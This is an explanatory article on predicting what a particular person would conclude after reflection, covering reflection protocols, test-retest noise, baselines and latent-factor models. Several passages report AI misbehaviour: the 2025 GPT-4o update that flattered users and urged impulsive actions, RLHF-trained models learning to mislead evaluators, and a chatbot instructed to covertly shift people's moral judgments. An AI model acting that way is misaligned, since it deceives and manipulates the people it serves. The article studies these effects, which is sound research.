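# Predicting what a particular person would conclude after reflection

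## What is being predicted, and after which kind of reflection

People often answer a question one way when they have a few seconds and another way after they have read about it, talked it over or lived with the consequences. Some researchers try to predict a particular person's later answer without having the person go through that process. The prediction may come from a statistical model, a language model, a doctor or a relative, and it is usually based on the person's own quick answers and other people's considered answers.

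In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides from 2017, Evans gives the example of an invented person called Alice. She reads a line from a 2012 interview in which Mitt Romney claimed to have cut the government of Massachusetts, rather than just slowed its growth. After 20 seconds, she gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. Her estimate is 40% at one minute, 20% at a little over five minutes, and 25% at nine minutes. After long deliberation and research (Evans suggests something like five days), it is 0%.

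A quick reaction is the answer a person gives within seconds, without research or discussion, such as Alice's 20-second answer. A reflective verdict, such as her final answer, is the answer the same person gives, or would give, after a specified process of reflection. The reflection protocol specifies that process by setting how much time the person has, what information and which discussions or experiences they get, and in what order.

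A stated view is what the person now says they think or want. It can be a quick reaction or the product of long thought, as with someone who has argued about nuclear power for twenty years. It may also answer a more general question than a quick reaction does. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, separates a survey about attributes in general from a task of rating one response. A person can sincerely rank brevity first in the survey and then rate a longer answer higher. The study also notes that preferences often form only when someone asks about them.

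Alice changes her mind about some claims but not others. On the claim that Barack Obama would enforce Sharia law, she answers 0% at every stage. On a claim about Keynesian economics, she stays at 50% for nine minutes and ends at 20%. Much of the difficulty of prediction is in telling from the first few seconds whether her answer will change.

### Truth, clicks and averages

A predictor of Alice's verdict is not trying to find out whether Romney cut the government. Her verdict and the truth will often agree, since research tends to bring people closer to the facts. But Alice may research badly, and then the correct prediction is her wrong answer. Evans adds that the judgments he ultimately cares about depend on preferences, where there may be no fact to find. Even on factual questions the gap is measurable. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments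 with Machine Learning*, collected fast and slow judgments from several hundred people, and a rule that knew the true answers and predicted them with full confidence made larger errors than a rule that always predicted 50%. (Few people get to full confidence in a few minutes. Knowing the truth did help once the rule predicted a more typical level of confidence.)

What Alice will do next is yet another target for prediction. Evans and colleagues describe a student looking for video lectures. Clicks and likes mostly reflect how a lecture looks at first glance, but the student would rather have the opinion of someone who had tracked down its sources. A first glance and a careful check would lead to the same judgment of a lecture with inaudible sound, but to different judgments of one that is polished and full of errors.

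Evans also describes a second person, Bob, who after nine minutes puts the Romney claim at 70%, while Alice puts it at 25%. Their average, 47.5%, matches neither person's view. Bob's answers are useful evidence about Alice if their answers to other questions have tended to change in similar ways, but the goal is still to predict Alice's answer. A method that estimates public opinion very well can be nearly useless for predicting one person's answer.

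### Why anyone wants the prediction

One reason is that slow judgments take a long time to collect. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans, estimates that a single one might take five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, collecting thousands of examples to train a machine-learning system would take many thousands of hours. A doctor's advice after a thorough examination and a researcher's opinion of a paper after a careful read are also slow to collect. Quick reactions take almost no time, and websites already hold enormous numbers of them, so it would be convenient if many quick answers and a few slow ones could replace many slow ones.

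Sometimes the person can no longer answer, as when a patient is unconscious and the family and doctors have to work out what the patient would have chosen.

The third reason comes from AI training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people (or models standing in for them) judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones judged best. Those judgments are mostly quick reactions. Evans worried that an easily collected signal like this correlates with slow judgment at first, so optimizing for it seems to work for a while and then goes wrong.

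OpenAI ran into something like this in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) names a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as one likely contributor. Small trials before the launch had suggested that users liked the new version. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much effect the clicks alone had, but OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had conceded that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

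In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment. They trained one shopping chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome, using a language model as the judge in both cases. Then 200 people shopped with one chatbot or the other. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy, and rated the service on a five-point scale. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

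Before the outcome, the two chatbots were rated almost equally, at 3.74 for the one that had learned from immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. After the outcome, the first scored 2.65 and the second 3.71. Liang and colleagues measured regret by whether buyers would return the item, and found rates of 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. This is an easy case, though, because the experimenters had assigned the requirements. Buyers only had to learn a fact, not rethink what they wanted.

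Quality can also improve without a matching rise in approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. Rewarding correctness directly instead raised correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell.

### A verdict needs a protocol

A prediction of what Alice would think after reflection can be right or wrong only if it specifies the kind of reflection. She might reach three different conclusions after five days with a search engine, five days with her brother and five days as a state budget official. Researchers have used very different protocols, and the differences are easy to overlook when all the results are called considered judgments.

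| Protocol | Time | Information | Interlocutors | Experience of the outcome | Moment of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More minutes (Evans and colleagues, estimation puzzles) | 15 seconds, then 60 more, then 180 more | Nothing from outside | None | None | End of each period |
| Web research (Evans and colleagues, political claims) | Periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds | A search engine | None | None | End of each period |
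| Deliberative poll | Set by the organisers | Balanced briefing | Other participants | None | Before and after |
| Living with the outcome (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*) | About two days | Whatever came up | Whoever came up | Sometimes | When a related email arrived |
| Guided dialogue (Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*) | Up to ten minutes | Considerations the chatbot raised | A chatbot | None | At once, and one task later |

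Extra minutes only let a person calculate and remember. They suit a puzzle like whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, where looking up the answer would spoil the exercise. They are poorly suited to Alice's question, because thinking won't tell her what happened to the Massachusetts payroll. Evans and colleagues therefore allowed web searches for political claims. In both tasks people could stop before the time limit, so a "slow" judgment might take less than 30 seconds. Knowing how people used the time and resources they were given requires a record separate from the protocol.

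A deliberative poll is a survey taken before and after participants receive balanced briefings and discuss the issues. It adds other people, who bring arguments that Alice would never have looked for, and an organiser who decides what counts as balanced.

Living with an outcome gives people information that no briefing contains. For a film, that means watching it, and *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compares people's guesses about films with the ratings they later gave. The outcome of advice is harder to pin down. Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again when an email on the same subject arrived, on average 44 hours later. Participants rated 71 conversations twice, and their trust rating changed for 40 of them, falling for 32. One participant had relied on a chatbot's answer to confidently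 tell colleagues about a workplace policy, then heard from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

That study is very small, most of the conversations it captured were about homework, and trust was the only one of five ratings that changed by a statistically significant amount (p = .045). The extension also could not determine whether the email meant that anyone had acted on the advice. More awkwardly, one participant said the repeated questions had made her warier of the chatbot's praise, so asking for a second rating was part of the treatment.

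In a guided dialogue, an interviewer or a program asks the questions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through reflection on how an AI system should behave, on the theory that people don't have fully formed preferences in a new context and have to develop them. If that is right, the guide helps shape those preferences.

### One person, two verdicts

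Suppose Nadia is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they are. She scores moving 4 points higher than staying for her career and 5 points lower for the relationship. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to her career and $1-w$ the weight she gives to the relationship. She will move if $4w > 5(1-w)$, which simplifies to $w > 5/9 \approx 0.56$.

Nadia's quick reaction, with equal weights, is to stay. An evening with a career adviser who emphasizes the next ten years might raise $w$ to 0.6, so that she moves. A weekend alone in the new city might lower it to 0.4, so that she stays, more firmly than before. Her scores are the same in both cases, and nobody has lied to her. Talking to an adviser and spending a weekend in the city are both reasonable ways to think about a job offer.

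*Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (2026) formalizes the pattern. In its model, deliberation makes one of two dimensions of the consequences more salient, and anyone who reverses their preference between two options must switch to the one that is strictly better on that dimension. So anyone who knows Nadia's scores and chooses her protocol knows which way she can change her mind.

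The nudge need not be deliberate. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas and fill in a standard questionnaire about values. In the middle round, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed set of considerations written by the same three models. The researchers named no values in the chatbots' instructions and told them not to recommend a course of action. Even so, participants who talked with a chatbot put more weight on personal goals relative to social ones than those who read the considerations, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without a chatbot.

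These are averages over groups, and the advice people wrote did not detectably converge, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's decision changed. But it makes Nadia's case plausible for people who are close to deciding the other way, and it means that a questionnaire given right after a conversation can measure a different effect from one given a little later.

Waiting for the effect to wear off will not always work, either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 people rate moral scenarios, then discuss four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The instructed chatbot could make people's judgments either stricter or more lenient. The shifts were larger two weeks later, and the control conversations changed nothing. Participants didn't notice the persuasion and rated both chatbots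 equally likable. The study was small and tested deliberate persuasion, so it doesn't show what effect an honest interlocutor would have. But if a protocol specifies only "ten minutes of discussion with an AI system", the same person could evidently reach opposite verdicts depending on how the system was instructed.

A usable target therefore has to fill in some blanks. For Nadia it could look like this:

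- Person and question: Nadia, "Will you take the job?", answered yes or no.
- Time: one week, with at least three hours set aside for the decision.
- Information: the contract and a cost-of-living comparison first, then a written case for each side, in random order.
- Interlocutors: her partner and one friend of her choosing; no adviser and no chatbot.
- Experience: one weekend in the new city.
- Moment of measurement: the morning after the week ends, and again a month later, before she has to sign.
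- Who chose all this: Nadia, before she saw any of the material.

When specifying a prediction, people most easily forget to say when the person's judgment will be measured. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it by their preferences at some final time $T$, and notes that the answer depends on $T$. Nadia may reach one conclusion on reflection a month later and a different one ten years later.

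The last blank is there because whoever designs the week can influence what Nadia concludes. An employer would probably leave out her partner. Nadia may bias the protocol too, by avoiding the friend who would talk her out of it, but that bias would at least be her own.

### Why watching behaviour does not settle it

A simpler approach would be to skip the reflection and infer what people want from what they do. With enough purchases, votes and clicks, a person's mistakes ought to average out, leaving their values. In machine learning, this technique is called inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes behaviour and infers a reward function, which is a numerical score for how much the person values each action in each situation.

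Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot infer a person's values from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents the person's values, and a planner $p$, which represents everything that turns those values into action, including knowledge, reasoning, biases and slips. Together the two produce the person's behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly, for every situation, cannot identify $R$, because any reward function fits the behaviour given a suitable planner. The proof only needs a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

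Their poker example is less abstract. A player has a strong hand against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence, and she calls, which means she stays in and lets the cards decide. Two accounts fit:

- She wants the money, and judging by the cards she thinks Bob's hand is weaker.
- She wants Bob to win, and judging by his confidence she thinks his hand is stronger.

The two motives lead to the same call in this hand, even though they are exact opposites. Whichever way the cards fall, she is making a mistake according to one of the accounts.

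The trick works for any planner $p$. Its reverse, defined by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, does for each reward what $p$ would do for the opposite reward. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. Someone who competently pursues what they want therefore always behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and reliably bungles the pursuit of it.

If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, then preferring simpler descriptions gives little reason to reject the second one, though most people would call it contrived. Its two minus signs add almost nothing to the length. Worse, some absurd descriptions are among the simplest available, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that any description we would find reasonable has to be longer, because it must record exactly how strong each bias is and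 where it operates.

In practice one would watch the poker player in other hands, especially when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but say that treating those hands as evidence already relies on assumptions about how people behave when they know the facts. They call such assumptions normative, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to value, or what counts as roughly rational, that observation cannot supply. The field still relies on them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods of economists and computer scientists and report that both groups assume people maximize expected reward, and that even then several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model human error also assumed that a person's way of acting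 stays fixed over time, which makes them poorly suited to studying changes of mind.

The result is less of a problem for prediction than it may seem. If two accounts of Alice agree about what she would do in every situation, they also agree about what she would say after five days of research, since that is one of the situations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, compares the accounts to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so either can be used for forecasting.

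Real predictors, however, have only a small sample of Alice's behaviour, most of it quick. Her answer of 50% after 20 seconds could still become 0% or 100% after reflection. To choose between those, a predictor needs either reflective verdicts that someone has collected (hers on other questions, or other people's on this one) or an explicit assumption about how her quick answers go wrong.

Even complete knowledge of Nadia's behaviour would not show whether her decision after the adviser or her decision after the weekend is her real preference, and which is a mistake. Whoever applies those labels is making their own judgment. Philosophers dispute whether a person has any reason to follow such an idealized preference, meaning what they would want if they were better informed, more rational or more reflective.

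Asking Nadia which decision was the mistake is sensible, but her answer may depend on when and how she is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

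## Setting a fair test: how far verdicts move and how repeatable they are

A program that predicts reflective verdicts with 82% accuracy could be very good or close to useless, depending on how many people would have kept their quick answers anyway and how often people give a different answer when simply asked the same question again.

### Two rules that need no insight

The quick-answer baseline predicts that a person's answer after reflection will be the same as the one they gave in the first few seconds. If 80 out of 100 people keep their answers, the baseline is right 80% of the time, and a model that scores 78% on the same people does worse than repeating their quick answers.

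The other simple rule ignores the person and predicts the group average or, for a choice between two options, the majority's choice. Its accuracy depends on how much people agree. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. In one pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week afterwards, while the second would gain 10 years and could not work at all. Participants chose the first patient 99.7% of the time, so a program that always picks that patient is nearly always right without using any information about the participant. In another pair, one patient had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, but the other would gain ten more years of life. Participants split 53 to 47, so the majority rule would be right only about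 53% of the time.

Either rule can be the stronger one, so a test has to report both.

The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor can reach, given how often people contradict themselves when asked again. If Alice would say yes on Monday and no on Thursday for no reason she could name, even someone who knew her perfectly could not reliably predict which answer a researcher records. A score of 82% is impressive if the better of the two rules gets 60% and the ceiling is 85%, but not if that rule gets 80% and the ceiling is 95%.

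### A few more minutes of thought

The two-response design is a standard way for psychologists to compare a person's first answer with a more considered one. A participant reads a dilemma, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They must answer before a tight deadline while holding a complicated visual pattern in memory, which leaves them little capacity to think. Then they see the dilemma again and can take as long as they like to answer.

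Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, used this design to test the popular theory that people's gut reaction forbids killing the one person, and that only effortful thought leads some of them to accept it for the sake of the five. If the theory were right, most people who accepted the sacrifice after reflection would have rejected it at first. But in the vast majority of cases they had already accepted it under time pressure, according to De Neys's (2020) summary of the results in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*.

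*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023), a later review, finds the same pattern in logic puzzles and in games about sharing money. People rarely correct their first answer. The review also cites a large study in which preventing people from deliberating lowered their accuracy on classic reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. So deliberation helps a little, on average, even on problems designed to trick intuition.

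This may support the quick-answer baseline less strongly than it appears to, because the "vast majority" is a share of the people who ended up on one side. A predictor has only the first answers and needs to know what share of people keep them, which can be very different. In an invented example, 80 of 100 people accept the sacrifice at first and 20 reject it. After reflection, 76 of the 80 keep their view, and 8 of the 20 switch to accepting. Of the 84 who finally accept, 76 had accepted from the start, or about 90%. Yet 40% of those who first rejected the sacrifice changed their minds, so for them the quick-answer baseline is not much better than guessing.

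De Neys concedes that no deadline can guarantee that participants did no thinking before their first answer, although tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks have generally left the results unchanged. This uncertainty matters a great deal for theories about intuition but less for forecasting, where a quick reaction is whatever a person says within the time allowed.

In a similar experiment, Vega and colleagues found that few participants switched from one type of moral judgment to the other, but many revised how strongly they held their judgment. The researchers also asked participants how right their first answer felt. These ratings predicted who would revise and how long they would spend rethinking. Extreme first answers came faster and felt more right than moderate ones. Since asking this one question right after the quick answer helps predict who will change, a complicated model should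 have to predict better than a simple one that uses the ratings.

### Waiting, reading and talking

The two-response design gives people extra time but no new arguments. Four online experiments on trolley problems tested whether it is time or arguments that matters. In the third, 1,001 people read one of two versions. In one, they could pull a lever to send the trolley towards a single person, and in the other, they could push a man off a footbridge into its path. Some rated how permissible the act was straight away, and some waited two minutes first. Others read nine arguments against the most common judgment about their version, and some of them also waited two minutes before or after reading.

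Waiting alone did not change the ratings. In the lever version, where most people favour pulling it, arguments against pulling it lowered the ratings. The ratings were lowest when the wait came after the arguments, at 3.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.38 for people who answered right after reading. In the footbridge version, none of the conditions made a reliable difference. Arguments for the usual judgment, also tested in the first two experiments, had no effect on either version, perhaps because people think of them on their own.

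Each participant in these experiments gave only one rating, so the results show that arguments shift a group's average, but not which people they shift or how many. Someone building a predictor for Alice needs answers from the same people before and after the arguments.

The kind of thinking also matters. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences. A longer protocol can also move verdicts further than two minutes of reading, since students who took an introductory course in moral philosophy changed their views substantially on several controversies.

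Deliberative polls ask participants to do more than read, and they question the same people twice. Between 2019 and 2022, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran three polls called America in One Room, with 523, 962 and 582 participants. The topics included taxes and benefits in the first poll, climate and energy in the second, and voting rules in the third. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) re-examined the results and found that opinions had moved closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31.

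We can learn little about any one participant from these group averages. If half the participants move up by two points and half move down by two, the average doesn't change, although everyone has changed their mind. A forecaster who knew the average shift in advance could add it to each person's first answer, but a correction of a few tenths of a point will rarely turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

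Hewitt and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals, taken from the three polls and a fourth, the Meta Community Forum, which was about chatbots. Participants rated a handful of proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked about travel, so that the researchers could measure how much ratings change when people answer twice without discussing the topic in between.

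Among those who discussed the topic, a person's two ratings differed by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The 0.94 is the average size of individual differences regardless of direction, so it doesn't measure a net shift in opinion. Part of it is noise. If each rating varies randomly around the person's real view, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.83 points, two ratings of an unchanged view will differ by 0.94 points on average.

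Discussing the topic moved people's views significantly more than discussing travel did. Proposals that gained support in a deliberative poll also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations (p = .02 for the America in One Room proposals and p = .01 for the others), but there was no sign of this in the travel group.

Talking to the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together, however. The spread of opinion rose slightly, by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on the others, though not significantly more than in the travel group, and the gap between the parties did not change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more readily than a human opponent would, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, two protocols that move the average opinion in the same direction can change individuals' opinions differently. A model trained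 on how people's opinions change after talking to a chatbot may therefore be bad at predicting how they change after people talk to each other.

### Asking again a week later

A study of reflection may find that 15% of its participants switched sides on a question. We need to know how many would have switched without reflecting before we attribute the change to reflection.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, showed 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognize. The study gave participants nothing to read or discuss in between. On the footbridge dilemma, 48% gave a different rating the second time, and 10% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. On a dilemma about gas, 56% gave a different rating and 20% crossed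 the midpoint. Across all six dilemmas, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, which is within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 that the paper lists for older questionnaires and interviews on moral questions.

Some of these people may have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. But if between 10% and 20% of verdicts reverse over an ordinary week, a 15% reversal rate after a protocol is not clear evidence that the protocol had any effect.

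The correlation also points to a third simple rule, which is harder to beat than the other two. Say the average rating is 4 and Alice gives a 6. Copying her answer predicts 6, and the group average predicts 4. If ratings are equally spread out both times, the best straight-line guess is

$$4 + 0.66 \times (6-4) \approx 5.3$$

because an extreme answer is partly a matter of chance and tends to drift back towards the middle. Measured by average squared error, with the group average set to 1, copying the first answer scores 0.68 and the blend scores 0.56 (lower is better). A model could beat both the quick-answer baseline and the group average this way without having learned anything about reflection.

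The kidney studies repeated their questions many more times. In the larger of the two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. For these pairs, the researchers calculated how often each person made their more common choice.

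| Pair of patients | Accuracy of always predicting the majority's choice | Accuracy of always predicting the person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Knowing the person doesn't improve predictions on the uncontroversial pairs, but it could improve accuracy by 16 to 34 percentage points on the controversial ones, so a test of personal prediction should use those. Even on the controversial pairs, a predictor that knew everyone's usual choice would be wrong about one time in seven or eight. Misclicks don't seem to explain these errors, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

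People differed a lot in how consistent they were, and they were less consistent on pairs they found difficult.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Often a researcher has only two answers from each person and knows how often they match. Suppose that repeated yes/no answers agree 85% of the time. Assume that each person has a settled view, that each answer departs from it with the same probability $e$, and that one slip makes another neither more nor less likely. Two answers agree when both are faithful or both are slips, so

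$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.85$$

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{0.7}}{2} \approx 0.082$$

Each answer therefore differs from the person's own settled view about 8.2% of the time. A predictor that knew every settled view would match 91.8% of the recorded answers, so that is the ceiling on accuracy.

The 91.8% figure is the highest ceiling that fits the data. Suppose instead that 70 people in 100 never contradict themselves and the other 30 have no view and answer at random. Their repeated answers also agree 85% of the time, since the 30 agree with themselves half the time by chance. But nobody can predict a random answer better than chance, so the ceiling is 85%. Without knowing how the slips are distributed among people, we can say only that the ceiling lies between 85% and 91.8%. Memory can also make people look more consistent than they are, because those who recall their first answer may repeat it, slip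 included.

The formula uses the share of *matching pairs* of answers, but the kidney studies report the share of answers that match a person's usual one, which is already an estimate of the ceiling. Putting 86% into the formula would give a ceiling of 92%, six points too high. The kidney measure also slightly overstates consistency when there are few repetitions, because a person's "usual" answer is whichever one they happened to give more often. Someone who flipped a coin every time would appear to be 66% consistent over six presentations and 59% over twenty.

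A bigger difference between these numbers and the ceiling for Alice's five-day verdict is that the kidney experiments measure how repeatable quick reactions are. Participants took under ten seconds, on average, to choose between the patients, and considered answers may be steadier. A researcher could test this by asking Alice for her verdict at the end of the five days and again a week later, which would catch slips in reporting it. But a second run of the whole protocol might have led her to different web pages and a different conclusion. To measure that variation, the researcher would have to send her through the protocol twice, and she would remember the first run during the second.

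### Telling a change of mind from a slip

Alice may give two different answers because she reconsidered or because she was tired. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that only the second should trouble a philosopher, since people are supposed to revise their judgments for good reasons. The distinction also matters to a forecaster, who might be able to predict a reasoned change from what Alice values and what she is about to learn, but can't predict whether she will be tired on a particular day.

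Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate the two in a larger kidney study. They analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients and eight facts about every patient. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time.

The researchers then looked past single answers to the pattern behind them. For each person and each session, they fitted a model that gives a weight to every fact, such as the number of child dependents or the years on the waiting list. If someone is merely careless, their answers should scatter around the same weights from one session to the next. If they have come to care more about waiting time, the weights themselves should move. To compare two sessions, Keswani and colleagues had both models choose between the patients in 10,000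 random pairs and calculated

$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of the pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6.

Scores tended to be lower when more time had passed between two sessions, which is decent evidence that something other than carelessness was involved. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same person will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, but that error should be about as large after two days as after ten.

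It is less clear whether the people had *reflected*. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have become bored and looked for a shortcut, and their choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why people change. They also found that models predicting the participants' choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and weights were both unstable, and that for those people the errors grew over time.

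Asking people to explain a choice can change it. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about the same kind of kidney decisions. Four changed their opinions during the discussion. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

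These rates are unreliable because they come from only 20 people. The four changes count as reflection if the protocol includes explaining one's choice to an interviewer, and otherwise as measurement error.

### Counting the people who change

Suppose 100 people give a quick answer and then a reflective verdict on a yes/no question, and 20 of them change their minds. A model flags 12 people as likely to change, and 7 of them do.

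| | Changed | Did not change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a change | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Model predicted no change | 13 | 75 | 88 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model is right about 7 + 75 = 82 people, so its accuracy is 82%, compared with 80% for the quick-answer baseline. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged people who changed, which is 7 out of 12, or 58%. Recall is the share of people who changed whom the model flagged, which is 7 out of 20, or 35%, so the model missed nearly two thirds of the people whose verdicts were hard to predict.

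The two-point gain is the seven correct flags minus the five false ones. A yes/no predictor beats the baseline only if more than half of its flags are correct, and with only twelve flags that can easily happen by luck. If each flag had a 50% chance of being correct, the model would get seven or more right 39% of the time.

Slips make the picture murkier still. Take the error rate from the first example, 8.2% for every answer, and apply it to both the quick reaction and the reflective verdict. Then 15 people in 100 would appear to change even if nobody's settled view had moved. To get 20 apparent changes, the number of people who really changed, as a share $m$ of the group, has to satisfy

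$$0.85m + 0.15(1-m) = 0.20$$

which gives $m \approx 0.07$. Only about seven of the 100 people would have changed their minds, and most of the 20 "changers" would be people who slipped once. On these assumptions the ceiling is 91.8%, so the model has covered 2 of the 11.8 points between the baseline and the best possible score, or about a sixth.

### A checklist

Someone reading a claim that a model predicts reflective verdicts, or planning to make one, can check a few things:

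- Score the changers separately. Report precision and recall for changes as well as overall accuracy, next to the quick-answer baseline, the group average and a blend of the two. For answers on a scale, also report the error for people who moved a long way.
- Check calibration, which means that among people to whom the model gives a 30% chance of changing, about 30% should change. Yes/no accuracy can hide a useful model. Suppose a model correctly gives half the group a 35% chance and the other half 5%. Nobody is above 50%, so it flags no one and its accuracy equals the baseline's, though it has found the people most worth asking again. A score based on the probabilities shows the difference: the average squared error is 0.16 for a rule that gives everyone 20%, and 0.14 for this model.
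- Hold out people as well as questions. A model that has seen Bob's verdicts on 50 pairs of patients may predict the fifty-first very well and still fail on a stranger. It may also do well on an old question, where it has other people's verdicts to learn from, and fail on a new one. The test should match the intended use.
- Measure verdicts twice, at least for some of the participants, and ask a comparison group the same questions at the same times without the reflection. The repeated verdicts give an estimate of the ceiling, and the comparison group shows how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

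## Latent-factor models and their first direct test

A rule that blends Alice's quick answer with the group average makes the same prediction for everyone who gave that answer. Telling these people apart requires more evidence about each of them, and the obvious source is their answers to other questions. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's answers from those of people who answered other questions similarly. Film sites such as MovieLens use it to predict how a member would rate a film they haven't seen.

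A common way to do this is with a latent-factor model, which gives each person and each question a few hidden numbers and predicts answers from how those numbers combine. A program picks the numbers that best reproduce the answers it already has.

### Building the model

The data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. Each cell has space for a quick answer and a considered one, both on a scale from 0 to 1 (for example, the probability that a claim is true). The table has most of the quick answers but is missing most of the considered ones, because they take so long to collect. The task is to predict the missing considered answers.

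The simplest guess for a missing considered answer is $\mu_q$, the question's average over everyone who has given one. A person's residual is their considered answer minus that average. If Alice's considered answer is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, her residual is 0.2.

The hidden numbers are there to explain the residuals. With one number per person, $p_u$, and one per question, $v_q$, the predicted answer of person $u$ to question $q$ is

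$$\hat{y}_{uq} = \mu_q + p_u v_q$$

Here $p_u$ is the person's factor and $v_q$ is the question's loading. Suppose the factor measures how much people distrust politicians. Distrustful people would then answer higher than average on a question with a loading of 1 and lower than average on a question with a loading of −1, and their distrust would make no difference on a question with a loading near 0. Models used in practice usually have several factors per person, multiply each factor by the question's loading on it, and add up the products.

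The program finds the factors and loadings together, by minimizing

$$\sum_{(u,q)} \left(y_{uq} - \mu_q - p_u v_q\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u p_u^2 + \sum_q v_q^2\right)$$

The first sum adds the squared errors over the cells that contain a considered answer $y_{uq}$. The second part penalizes large factors and loadings. Without it, a model with enough hidden numbers could reproduce every answer in the table, including the slips, and predict new ones badly. One way to minimize the total is to hold the loadings fixed while solving for the people's factors, then hold the factors fixed while solving for the loadings, and repeat until the numbers barely change.

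Nothing in this calculation labels the factor "distrust". If we flip the sign of every factor and every loading, the predictions stay the same. To name a factor, we have to look at the questions with large loadings and guess.

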